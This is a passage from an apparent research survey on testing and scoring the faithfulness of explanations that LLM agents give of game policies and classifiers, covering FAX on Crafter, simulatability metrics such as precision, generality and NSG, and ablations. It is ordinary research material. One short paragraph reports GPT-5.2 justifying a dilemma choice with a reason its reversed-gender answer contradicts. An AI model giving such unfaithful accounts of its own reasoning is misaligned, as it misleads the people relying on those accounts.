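Sometimes even the largest edit doesn't reveal a feature's influence, because the tool reports only the action with the highest estimated reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy estimates a reward of 5.0 for fleeing and 3.0 for attacking. Setting health to full changes the estimates to 3.5 and 3.2. The policy still flees, but the gap has shrunk from 2.0 to 0.3, so health clearly influenced the decision. An agent could see this if the tool also returned the estimates, which are direct outputs of the network too. For a credit classifier, the tool could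 likewise report the probability of approval along with the decision.

Large edits carry the opposite risk, since they are more likely to produce a state unlike anything in training. An agent with three tests can sensibly start with a substantial but realistic change and try a more extreme one only if the first has no effect. If the extreme edit has no effect either, the agent has good evidence against "the policy fled only because its health was low", but much less against "low health made it more inclined to flee". Because the wording of a claim affects which result would refute it, the agent should settle the wording before running the test.

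### Claims about plans

Ten of the benchmark's 41 scenarios concern the model's immediate or future plan. Editing the state shows only the next action, which can belong to many plans. If the policy moves left, it could be going to the table, the iron or the lake.

Another scenario is about whether the model would change its plan if it had the location of a diamond. The agent can put a diamond in view and run the policy, but the result is ambiguous. The policy might still move left because the diamond is also in that direction, or it might move right as a short detour before continuing with the old plan.

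It is better to translate a plan into a series of predictions. "The model plans to mine iron after making the pickaxe" implies that the model will move towards iron once it has the pickaxe, and mine the iron once it is facing it. The agent can build a state for each stage and check the model's action. It could also run the game forward, as AXIS reruns its traffic simulation, and check whether the model mines iron within the next 50 steps. Creatures in Crafter move randomly, so the agent would need to do this several times and count how often the model mines iron.

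These tests can show that the policy regularly mines iron after making a pickaxe, but not that it makes the pickaxe in order to mine iron. A network that rates each action separately may have no plan, only a tendency to take actions that led to rewards in training. "It usually mines iron next" would therefore be a safer final explanation than "it plans to mine iron".

### One state is not a rule

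Users often want general rules. The benchmark's question "When does the model attack a monster?", for example, isn't about a particular moment, but the agent answers it from one starting state and a few edits. Kim and colleagues warn that a "verified" claim isn't necessarily correct everywhere, because FAX checks local claims with the tools, states and edits available.

Some simple statistics show how little a few tests can say about a rule. Suppose that an agent tests "the model always avoids zombies" on *n* states chosen at random from normal play, and finds no exceptions. With 95% confidence, the true share of exceptions could still be as high as

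1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is 63% for three states and 14% for 20, and it takes about 300 states to bring it down to 1%. FAX's three tests are edits of the same state, so they probably resemble each other more than random states would and support an even weaker conclusion.

A single exception refutes a claim that the model "always" does something, so it makes sense to look for exceptions where they are most likely. To test a claim that the model always avoids zombies, the agent might try a state with full health and an iron sword. If it finds no exception, it should still name the conditions it tested so that users can rely on the claim, as in "In this state, the model moved away from the zombie at both low and high health."

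Testing many states would be the natural way to support broader claims. The target model usually takes little compute to run, and most of the extra compute FAX needs goes to the LLM's planning and writing. An agent could plan one test and have a program apply it to hundreds of saved states from past games. The result might be "The model moved away from the zombie in 87% of 500 states", which is general and based directly on the model's behaviour.

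### How much a filter can improve a draft

Because the tests make mistakes in both directions, some false claims survive and some true ones are lost. How many depends on the draft as well as on the tests. Assume that 40% of the claims in a set of drafts are true, and that 80% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones pass. These numbers are invented, not measured. Out of 100 claims:

| | In the drafts | Pass | Removed |
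|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| False claims | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 53 |

Of the 47 survivors, 32 are true, or 68%. This is a big improvement on 40%, but almost a third of the surviving claims are still false, and the filter has removed a fifth of the true ones. In general, if a share *p* of the draft's claims are true, and true and false claims pass at rates *t* and *f*, then

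share of survivors that are true = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same tests would raise the share of true claims from 70% to 88% in one draft, and from 10% to only 26% in another. A draft therefore still needs good evidence even when the tests are good.

If each claim that survives verification has a 68% chance of being true, and errors are independent, the chance that all five surviving claims in an explanation are true is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. For a user who needs every claim to be right, a short explanation with two well-tested claims may be more useful than a thorough one with ten.

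Running each claim through a second, independent round of tests would raise the share of surviving claims that are true to 87%, but it would also raise the share of true claims rejected from 20% to 36%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the same LLM would plan both rounds, and a claim that passed because of a poor test might well get a similar test again. If several causes were each enough to produce a behavior, a true claim about one of them would fail every test that edited only that cause.

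Removing all claims whose tests were inconclusive leaves fewer false claims in the explanation, but it also removes more true ones, especially those about plans and long-term goals, which are hardest to test. Keeping the untested or unresolved claims with a clear label, such as "not confirmed by testing", preserves the information, but readers may overlook the label.

Researchers could measure the pass rates instead of assuming them. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does something similar for LLM answers based on documents. An LLM first labels a set of claims as supported or not, and the system uses these labels to set the threshold for filtering new ones. For explanations of a target model, the labels could come from policies with hand-written rules, like those in Zhang and colleagues' search-and-rescue game. The true reasons for each action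 are known for these policies, so researchers could count how many true and false claims pass. They could include rules with "or" in them, since a test set in which every action has a single cause would make the filter look better than it is.

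## How is faithfulness scored by predicting what the model will do?

Researchers can score an explanation without knowing the model's true reasons by testing whether it helps readers predict what the model will do on new inputs. An explanation that accurately describes what drives the model should improve those predictions. Researchers call this property simulatability, and the person or LLM who makes the predictions is the simulator.

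Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two versions of the task, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had outlined in 2017:

- In forward simulation, the simulator sees an input and an explanation, and predicts the model's output for that input.
- In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input.

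Suppose a classifier rejects a loan applicant and the explanation blames a short credit history. In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the decision on this applicant, which is easy if the explanation reveals it. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator might predict the decision on the same applicant with a longer history. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what the applicant wants to know, and the studies described below all use it.

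Hase and Bansal tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's behavior, and found that they clearly helped in very few cases. People's ratings of the explanations didn't indicate how much the explanations helped them, so asking readers whether an explanation is good can't replace testing their predictions.

Such studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains an algorithm on the information a person would receive and measures its accuracy on new cases. Researchers can then discard unhelpful explanation methods before running a user study. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also trains its simulator, which has the same architecture as the model it predicts. Many recent studies instead use an LLM as the simulator, since it can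 read explanations without such training. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that an LLM can make predictions without using the explanation.

### Precision and generality

Suppose an LLM answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though "no" is correct. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce two scores.

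They first have an LLM write several new inputs to which the explanation seems relevant. A simulator then predicts the model's output on each, or marks the input as one that the explanation doesn't settle. Chen and colleagues drop the unsettled inputs and call the rest C\*. If h(x′) is the simulator's prediction for input x′ and M(x′) is the model's actual output, then

precision = (number of inputs in C\* for which h(x′) = M(x′)) / |C\*|

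generality = 1 − (average similarity between two inputs in C\*)

Precision measures how often the explanation leads to the right prediction, and generality measures the variety of inputs the explanation applies to. For questions in ordinary language, Chen and colleagues calculate the similarity between inputs from shared words and phrases or from sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers.

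People disagree about what an explanation implies about a model's other answers. If an LLM compares average lifespans to conclude that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human, some readers think they can predict how it will answer a question about turtles and sharks, and others don't. Chen and colleagues therefore asked simulators whether the explanation logically entails an answer. Simulators could fill gaps with common knowledge, such as the fact that pigs are omnivores, but had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant.

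Both scores are easy to compute for a small invented example. A classifier has rejected a low-income renter who has one year of credit history and wants a large loan. The explanation is "The model rejects anyone with less than two years of credit history." An evaluator tests it on five other applicants:

| Applicant | Credit history | Income | Loan | Home | Prediction | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
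| A | 1 year | High | Large | Rents | Reject | Reject |
| B | 1 year | High | Small | Owns | Reject | Approve |
| C | 1 year | Low | Small | Rents | Reject | Reject |
| D | 1 year | Low | Large | Owns | Reject | Reject |
| E | 6 years | Low | Large | Rents | Can't tell | Approve |

The explanation isn't enough to predict the model's decision on E, because the model might reject people with long histories for other reasons. The prediction is right for three of the other four applicants, so precision is 3/4. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these four applicants, where similarity is the share of the four features on which two applicants match. Every pair matches on exactly two features, so the average similarity is 0.5 and generality is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

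A narrower explanation, "The model rejects low-income renters with less than two years of credit history," might well have perfect precision. But any two applicants it covers match on at least three features, so its generality can't exceed 0.25. Chen and colleagues report both scores because an explanation can gain precision by covering fewer cases.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain their own answers on two tasks. Precision averaged 80% for yes/no questions that require several facts, and 89% for choosing which of two replies people would prefer. Both tasks have only two possible answers, which makes high precision easier to reach. To check the score, they forced the models to justify the answer they were less likely to give. Precision on the yes/no questions fell from 83% to 38%, so the score can detect very bad explanations.

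Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (about 0.01 to 0.02). The plausibility ratings were noisy, but different people's ratings still correlated at about 0.38, so noise alone is unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship. Training an LLM on human approval may therefore do little to make its explanations more precise.

A true explanation can still get a low score. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly, yet no person could use them to predict what it will do.

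### When the output is a text

A simulator can predict "approve" or "reject", but not the exact wording of a news summary. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, solve this by breaking the explanation into atomic units, which are separate pieces of information. A new input x′ counts as simulatable only if every unit has a counterpart in it. For those inputs,

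precision = (units of the explanation that appear in the output M(x′)) / (all units of the explanation)

For example, an LLM might explain that its summaries include the key event, the number of people affected and an official's reaction. If a new article contains all three but the summary leaves out the official's reaction, precision is 2/3. The calculation of generality stays the same.

When GPT-4 Turbo explained its own news summaries, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 and generality about 0.5. For its answers to medical questions, precision was 0.51 to 0.59 and generality 0.20 to 0.26. A symptom in a medical question doesn't reappear as a symptom in the advice, so Limpijankit and colleagues look for different units in each, the patient's details in the question and the suggested actions in the answer.

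The medical scores are harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations into units, and human annotators judged the split correct for 96% of the news explanations but only 57% of the medical ones. When Limpijankit and colleagues put the explanation in the prompt, the new outputs had a precision of 1.00, so a model that follows its explanation does score well. But a medical question can contain all the original details plus a new one that rightly changes the advice. For instance, someone with chest pain during exercise might mention a new high-caffeine supplement. An LLM that then recommends stopping the supplement gets a lower precision score, even though it hasn't contradicted anything it said earlier.

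The high scores for news have the opposite problem, because anyone would expect a news summary to mention the key event, even without reading the explanation.

### Crediting only what the explanation adds

The loan example has the same weakness. Someone who knew only that the classifier had rejected the original applicant could guess "reject" for A to D and also be right three times out of four. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this with a score they introduced in February 2026, normalized simulatability gain (NSG). The simulator predicts each output twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Both times it sees the original input and the model's answer. Then

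NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The numerator is the improvement, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. An NSG of 1 means that the simulator got every prediction right with the explanation, 0 means that the explanation did not change its accuracy, and a negative score means that it did better without the explanation.

Suppose the simulator now predicts the model's decision for all five applicants. Without the explanation, it predicts "reject" every time and is right about three of them (A, C and D), or 60%. With the explanation, it switches to "approve" for E and is right about four, or 80%. NSG is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so the explanation removed half of the errors.

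Mayne and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The LLMs explained their own yes/no answers, and five other LLMs acted as simulators. For most datasets, the changed inputs were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Using real records avoids the impossible cases that artificial edits can create. The table shows some of the results.

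| LLM | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |

Every LLM had a positive score overall, and the Qwen and Gemma rows here are the lowest and highest of the 18. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. NSG averaged 43% on the diabetes data and only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it was avoiding active intervention, but it chose to swerve when the genders were reversed.

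Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading it, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. This could overstate the harm, because all five might have been wrong without the explanation too.

The score also depends on the simulator. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, which gives NSGs of about 34% and 23%. Part of the gain came from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict that any change to the input would change the answer. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 39% of cases without explanations and 20% with them. NSG is therefore best for comparing explanations given to the same simulators.

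### From self-explanation to explanation agents

Most of this research scores explanations that LLMs give of their own answers. The method also works for explanation agents, because it requires only the explained model's outputs and doesn't depend on who wrote the explanation. Some of the scoring is easier when the explained model is a typical credit classifier, because it gives the same answer every time. LLMs can answer the same question differently each time, and Mayne and colleagues estimate that this alone capped Qwen3-32B's NSG at 78%. A credit classifier also gets all its facts from the input, so the simulator doesn't have to guess what outside knowledge the model uses.

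NSG scores for self-explanations don't apply to explanations of other models. Mayne and colleagues replaced each LLM's self-explanation with the self-explanation of an LLM from another family that had given the same answer. Average NSG fell in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They interpret this as evidence that LLMs have some privileged knowledge of themselves. An explanation agent lacks such knowledge when it describes a classifier.

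The small size of the drop in scores is more important for explanation agents. About nine tenths of the gain remained when the simulator read an explanation of a different model's answer. LLMs probably weigh evidence about heart disease or income in similar ways, so an explanation of one model's answer also helps predict another's. Similarly, an agent that writes entirely from its prior could score well on a conventional target model, though less easily on Kim and colleagues' Crafter policies.

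### Five predictions about a Crafter policy

Kim and colleagues give an evaluator LLM the game state, the user's question and the finished explanation. The evaluator writes five predictions. Each contains a claim from the explanation, an edit to the game state that would test the claim, and the action the policy should take after the edit if the claim is true. A program then makes each edit and runs the policy. A prediction is correct if the policy takes exactly the expected action, and the explanation's score is the share of correct predictions.

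In an invented example, a policy with low health moves right when a zombie appears on its left. The explanation is "The model moved away from the zombie because its health was low."

| State edit | Expected action | Policy's action | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise health to the maximum | Attack | Move right | No |
| Lower health further | Move right | Move right | Yes |
| Put the zombie on the right instead | Move left | Move up | No |
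| Add a second zombie on the left | Move right | Move right | Yes |
| Make it night | Move right | Move right | Yes |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. The protocol's main strength is that the policy's own action, not the evaluator LLM, determines which predictions are correct.

The example also shows why the score should be interpreted carefully. Moving up may also have taken the policy away from the zombie, but the prediction counts as wrong because the direction differs. All three correct predictions could have come from repeating the original action. Random guessing among Crafter's 17 actions would be right about 6% of the time, but repeating the original action could do much better. Unlike NSG, the protocol has no baseline without the explanation. Kim and colleagues say that FAX's average of 0.46 isn't the share of true statements in its explanations, and that the score is suited to comparing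 methods under the same evaluator.

The score corresponds to Chen and colleagues' precision, except that they drop inputs for which the explanation doesn't imply an answer. The Crafter evaluator has to make five predictions however little the explanation contains, so a vague explanation may lose points because the evaluator has to guess.

The tests also differ between explanations, and an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that covers the whole policy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and also report an informativeness score, but it is a weak proxy for generality. An LLM assigns the score by judging how confident a user would feel predicting what the model would do in new situations, and it is told to ignore whether those predictions would be right. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of test states for all explanations. With such a set,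 one could also calculate NSG by having the evaluator predict the same actions without an explanation.

The scores also depend on the evaluator. Kim and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-32B. When they repeated the scoring with the smaller Qwen3-8B, every method scored lower, and the two evaluators agreed only moderately. They didn't test whether people could predict the policies from the explanations.

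### Do LLM simulators predict as people do?

Earlier checks of LLM simulators were encouraging. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though that agreement was only fair to moderate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports less reassuring results. In the paper's experiment, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, before and after reading the model's explanation of an earlier answer.

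People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% after they saw the explanations, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Considering the same question a second time may explain some of that increase, but the increase fits the earlier evidence that explanations can make people feel more certain without making them more accurate.

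LLM simulators appeared to benefit much more than people did. In a larger set of tests with explanations by three LLMs, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker simulator and 15 for a stronger one. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because people had to guess every time, while the LLMs first decided whether they had enough information to infer an answer. On one set of yes/no questions, the weaker simulator scored only 40.5% without explanations, which is worse than chance. It had probably left many of them unanswered, so part of its gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the LLM's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time.

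The type of follow-up question also mattered. Across seven ways of writing the questions, people's accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82%, and the effect of the explanations ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six. Participants' written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, and did little when the question changed a condition the explanation didn't cover. Explanations could also distract people. One participant, after reading that other jobs are more dangerous than a mail carrier's, wrongly assumed that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

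An LLM's simulation score is therefore good evidence that an explanation contains usable information about the model, but much weaker evidence that a person would use that information.

### Attributions in words and free-text rationales

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used one test to compare kinds of explanation, including attributions that an LLM had put into words, as an explanation agent does. The explained models were three small LLMs that answer questions about a passage of text. GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of that model's first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

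| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Attribution: top sentence, in a template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Attribution: top sentence and words, in a template | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification the model wrote after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution, rewritten by an LLM | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
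| Attribution: top words, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

An attribution in a plain template helped the simulator far more than the same kind of evidence in fluent prose. Hong and Roth used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the evidence as prose, and told it to add nothing and produce one concise sentence. The prose probably left out details that the simulator needed and that the template kept by quoting the passage directly. This is a reason for an explanation agent to show the tool's output alongside its prose.

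The failure of single words may not extend to a credit classifier, because an input such as "income: $20,000" is clear without the context that a word taken from a passage needs.

The models' step-by-step reasoning scored highest, but much of its value was not specific to the model that wrote it. When GPT-5 mini read Llama's reasoning and predicted the other two models' answers, the gain averaged 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 when it predicted Llama's own answers. The reasoning mostly helped GPT-5 mini understand the passage, which made it easier to predict any model that had read the passage correctly.

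Hong and Roth also trained small student models to imitate the three LLMs, with and without explanations in the training data. Only the step-by-step reasoning consistently helped the students. For attributions in templates, the students' gains had little correlation, or even a negative one, with the gains for GPT-5 mini. An attribution can apparently help a simulator that can read it without teaching a student anything it can use later. A person who reads one explanation and then has to remember how the model works may be more like the student.

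## How much does testing the claims improve explanations?

On Kim and colleagues' Crafter benchmark, testing the claims more than doubled the simulation score. With explanations from FAX, the evaluator LLM predicted the policy's exact action in 46% of tests, compared with 20% for the best of four simpler methods.

### The Crafter results

The benchmark has 41 scenarios. Each combines one of ten questions with one of the three policies and a moment from a test game.

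| Type of question | Scenarios | What the user asks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 10 | What the model plans to do now, or later |
| Why | 10 | Why it collects wood, makes a pickaxe instead of a sword, or doesn't run from monsters |
| What if | 11 | What it would do with an empty inventory, without its wood pickaxe, or if it knew where a diamond was |
| Counterfactual | 10 | When it would attack a monster, or sleep |

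Every method started with a text description of the state, the policy's action, and how the policy rated its top few actions. The tools were SHAP, the MACE counterfactual search, the five-moment episode summary and state edits. In this implementation, a state edit returned the policy's reward estimates as well as its action.

Kim and colleagues compared five methods:

- A dashboard showed the tools' output without an LLM. It left out state edits, because someone has to choose each edit.
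- An LLM without tools answered in a single call.
- A free-form agent called whichever tools it wanted in one turn and answered in the next.
- A draft-only agent followed FAX's steps up to the draft and returned the draft as its answer.
- FAX tested the draft's claims before writing its answer.

Qwen3-32B wrote all the explanations and was also the main evaluator. Three runs of the 41 scenarios gave 123 explanations and 615 predictions for each LLM method. The table also shows scores from a smaller evaluator and the total tokens each LLM method used per question.

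| Method | Score (Qwen3-32B evaluator) | Score (Qwen3-8B evaluator) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 0.20 | 0.17 | – |
| LLM without tools | 0.14 | 0.06 | 500 |
| Free-form agent | 0.18 | 0.09 | 6,000 |
| Draft-only agent | 0.17 | 0.16 | 14,900 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.28 | 38,700 |

With the main evaluator, giving an LLM tools without verification raised its score by only 0.03 or 0.04. Kim and colleagues attribute this to unfaithful tools, which is probably part of the reason. But both agents without verification could also make state edits before they answered, so access to a faithful tool wasn't enough. An agent that chooses its edits before it has written anything can't choose them to test the specific claims it will make.

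A user would have had no warning that the untested drafts were so poor. The draft-only agent scored 0.99 out of 1 for both fluency and relevance, and FAX scored 0.97 and 0.98. Both scored 0.90 for informativeness, which is a little surprising because removing claims should leave the reader with less information. FAX may have replaced the removed claims with its test results. The LLM that graded informativeness may also have scored too generously to show a difference.

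### One draft, three endings

FAX gives the LLM a second look at its draft and a chance to rewrite it, and either of these might improve an explanation without any testing. Kim and colleagues checked this by taking the plan, tool results and draft from each of the 123 FAX runs and continuing them in three ways:

- FAX tested the claims and wrote a final answer.
- A reflection version asked the LLM to consider which parts of the draft to keep, revise or remove. It had no tools and no instruction to identify separate claims. It then wrote a final answer from almost the same prompt as FAX, including the advice to be conservative with conjectures.
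- The third version left the draft as it was.

FAX scored 0.40, and the other two both scored 0.18. The table compares them scenario by scenario.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval | Scenarios won / lost / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAX minus reflection | +0.22 | 0.16 to 0.28 | 34 / 4 / 3 |
| FAX minus draft | +0.22 | 0.15 to 0.28 | 29 / 5 / 7 |
| Reflection minus draft | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 15 / 16 / 10 |

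The reflection version did not beat the draft, which suggests that a second look, a rewrite or more cautious wording was not responsible for FAX's gain. Even the top of the reflection version's interval would account for less than a quarter of that gain. Luckier drafts can't explain it either, because all three versions started from the same ones.

FAX also beat reflection in some scenarios of every question type, since it did so in all but seven scenarios overall and each type has at least ten.

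The failure of reflection fits other research. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), LLMs largely can't correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and trying can make their answers worse. The survey describes a study of literary translation in which repeated revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, with less consistent gains in accuracy. In Crafter, the draft was already fluent, and rereading it couldn't reveal what the policy would do without its pickaxe. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training can teach an LLM to correct itself. But even a trained LLM can only guess how a policy responds to an edit if it has never seen the response.

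The intervals probably understate the uncertainty about new cases because the calculation treats the 41 scenarios as independent. The scenarios use only 14 game states, and one of Item Hoarder's states appears in six of them. This overlap can't explain a gain as large as 0.22, but three policies are a small sample for predicting the gain on a fourth.

### Why FAX scored 0.46 in one run and 0.40 in another

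The evaluator writes new predictions each time it scores an explanation, and some predictions are easier than others. Kim and colleagues say this is why FAX scored 0.46 in the main results but 0.40 in the ablation. They scored the three endings together, so the comparison between them is fair even though the absolute scores changed.

The drop is somewhat larger than expected from this alone. If all 615 predictions were independent, two scorings of the same explanations would typically differ by less than 0.03. Predictions drawn from the same explanation are probably correlated, which makes larger swings more likely. A gap of a few hundredths between methods scored in separate runs is weak evidence that one is better. This applies to most of the differences among the four simpler methods, but not to FAX's lead over them.

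The smaller evaluator, Qwen3-8B, changed the results more. FAX still ranked first, but its lead over the draft-only agent shrank from 0.29 to 0.12. Kim and colleagues point out that the evaluator must reason about states it has edited itself, which a weaker LLM does less well. FAX's advantage is therefore smaller when the reader of the explanation reasons poorly about Crafter.

Both evaluators belong to the same family as the LLM that wrote the explanations. This matters less here than when an LLM assigns the grades, because each prediction is checked against the policy's actual action. But Qwen3 may still interpret its own phrasing more accurately than another LLM would. Testing with evaluators from several companies, like the five LLMs that Mayne and colleagues used for self-explanations, would show whether it does.

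### What 0.46 means

A score of 0.46 means that, on average, 2.3 of five predictions matched the policy's action exactly, compared with fewer than one for the untested drafts. The score doesn't measure what share of the explanation's statements are true or what share of predictions a person would get right.

The Crafter score also doesn't measure how much the explanation contributed, because it lacks the before-and-after comparison that Hong and Roth use. The 0.14 for the LLM without tools is a rough substitute for a baseline, but it comes from explanations that could have misled the evaluator.

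The highest achievable score is also unknown. Even a completely true account of one decision may not be enough to predict which of 17 actions a policy will take after an arbitrary edit. Researchers could estimate the highest score by training or writing policies whose rules they know, describing those rules accurately, and scoring the descriptions in the same way. Until someone does, it's hard to tell whether 0.46 is halfway to that maximum or much closer.

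Even after FAX has tested an explanation's claims, an LLM that relies on the explanation gets the exact action wrong more often than right.

### The price of testing

FAX used 2.6 times as many tokens per question as the draft-only agent and 6.5 times as many as the free-form agent. Many of these tokens are repeated, because each stage resends the whole conversation to the LLM. FAX's largest call averaged 6,100 tokens, compared with 3,800 for the draft-only agent. A system that stores the repeated text between calls could avoid much of the extra computation.

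Kim and colleagues don't report how long users would wait or what they would pay, since both depend on the hardware and the provider. An extra 24,000 tokens seems modest for answering an applicant who disputes a loan decision, but would be harder to justify for routine explanations that nobody reads closely.

### More evidence or better-aimed evidence?

The ablation shows that the verification stage improves explanations, but not which part of the stage is responsible. Unlike the reflection version, FAX splits the draft into claims, plans tests that could refute them, and uses results from new runs of the target model. It also uses more tokens. Any of these differences might have produced much of the gain.

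The most useful missing experiment would give another agent the same number of state edits without aiming them at the draft's claims. A program could choose the edits at random, run them, and add the results to the conversation before the LLM rewrites its draft. If this raised the score from 0.18 to 0.35, most of FAX's gain would come from seeing more of the policy's behaviour, and developers could skip the elaborate planning. If the score stayed near 0.18, the gain would come from aiming the edits at the claims.

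Random edits could plausibly help by showing the agent how often the policy repeats its action after a change, which would help it predict the policy even without learning the reason. They would also fill the final answer with observed results, which the evaluator could turn into easy tests.

A second control would match the number of tokens. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), which studies when LLMs should check their answers to reasoning problems, argues that anyone who adds a second call should compare it with giving the first call more tokens. For Crafter, this would mean giving the draft-only agent another 24,000 tokens to call tools, think or write several drafts.

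Targeted checking can still help when token use is matched. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) uses LLMs to find defects in artificial websites that other researchers could use to train agents. With nearly the same number of tokens as a single LLM checker, a version that directed its checks at likely defects raised the share of feasible tasks from 70.4% to 87.4%. Finding website defects is quite different from explaining a policy, so this result only suggests that a matched comparison could favour FAX.

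It is also unclear whether FAX improves a draft by removing false claims or by adding true ones. It could add true ones because its final prompt includes the complete test results, which the LLM can write about freely. To find out, an experimenter could delete only the refuted claims from each draft. If the score barely rose, calling FAX a filter would be misleading.

### Would other LLMs gain as much?

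Every Crafter explanation came from Qwen3-32B, which seems to plan experiments poorly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had ten LLMs try to identify which of 20 chemical mechanisms was producing a set of simulated reactions. The LLM chose the starting concentrations for each of up to five experiments, and after each one it saw how well every mechanism fitted the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 identified the mechanism more often than two methods that used no LLM, one of which spread its experiments evenly over the possible conditions. Qwen3-32B did worse than both of those methods.

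The weaker LLMs usually recognised which mechanisms were still plausible. They were less reliable at predicting how results would differ between those mechanisms, and probably also at choosing experiments to distinguish them. FAX requires both skills, because each test involves choosing an edit and predicting the resulting action. A better LLM might refute more false claims and reject fewer true ones.

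A detailed prompt may not make up for a weak planner. When Kuroki and colleagues told nine of the LLMs to distinguish the hypotheses and predict how they would differ, LLM judges rated the predictions of all nine more highly. But the changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and none was distinguishable from zero. FAX's prompt has similar instructions to look for results that would refute a claim, but nobody has tested their effect.

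*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test of verification with several LLMs. Its agent, HYVE, explains the parts of small transformers whose true function is known. HYVE forms a hypothesis about each part, tests it by intervening on the network, and tries again if the test refutes it. The table shows how often HYVE correctly described what the whole network did, with and without the tests.

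| LLM | With tests | Without tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 24% |

Testing helped two of the LLMs a lot. For the other two, the difference was only about one network and three networks out of 84. Human raters scored Qwen3-Coder's test plans lowest for soundness, with an average of 0.71 out of 2, and GPT-5.4's highest, at 1.71. However, only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded. Coding errors should matter less in Crafter, where an agent only has to name the features it wants to change.

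These results suggest that verification helps more when the LLM can design a good test and carry it out. That makes FAX's large gain with Qwen3-32B somewhat unexpected, though state edits in Crafter may be easier to plan than experiments on chemical reactions or networks. But better LLMs could also write better first drafts, which would leave less for the tests to correct. Running FAX with two or three stronger LLMs would show which effect is larger.

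### Other environments and human readers

Crafter suits FAX well because its policies have unusual goals, which make an LLM's prior a poor guide. On three tabular datasets, where the prior is much better, the average scores were almost identical with verification (0.70) and without it (0.71).

LLMs' understanding of an environment also varies widely. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, asked three LLMs questions with exact answers about seven small environments, such as which action is best or whether success is still possible. The strongest, Qwen3.5, scored 0.99 on a river-crossing puzzle but only 0.59 on a factory-scheduling task, where random answers scored 0.53. The questions were about the best possible behaviour rather than what a particular policy does. But an agent that misunderstands an environment this badly would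 struggle to work out what a true claim implies there, and might reject the claim because its expectations were wrong.

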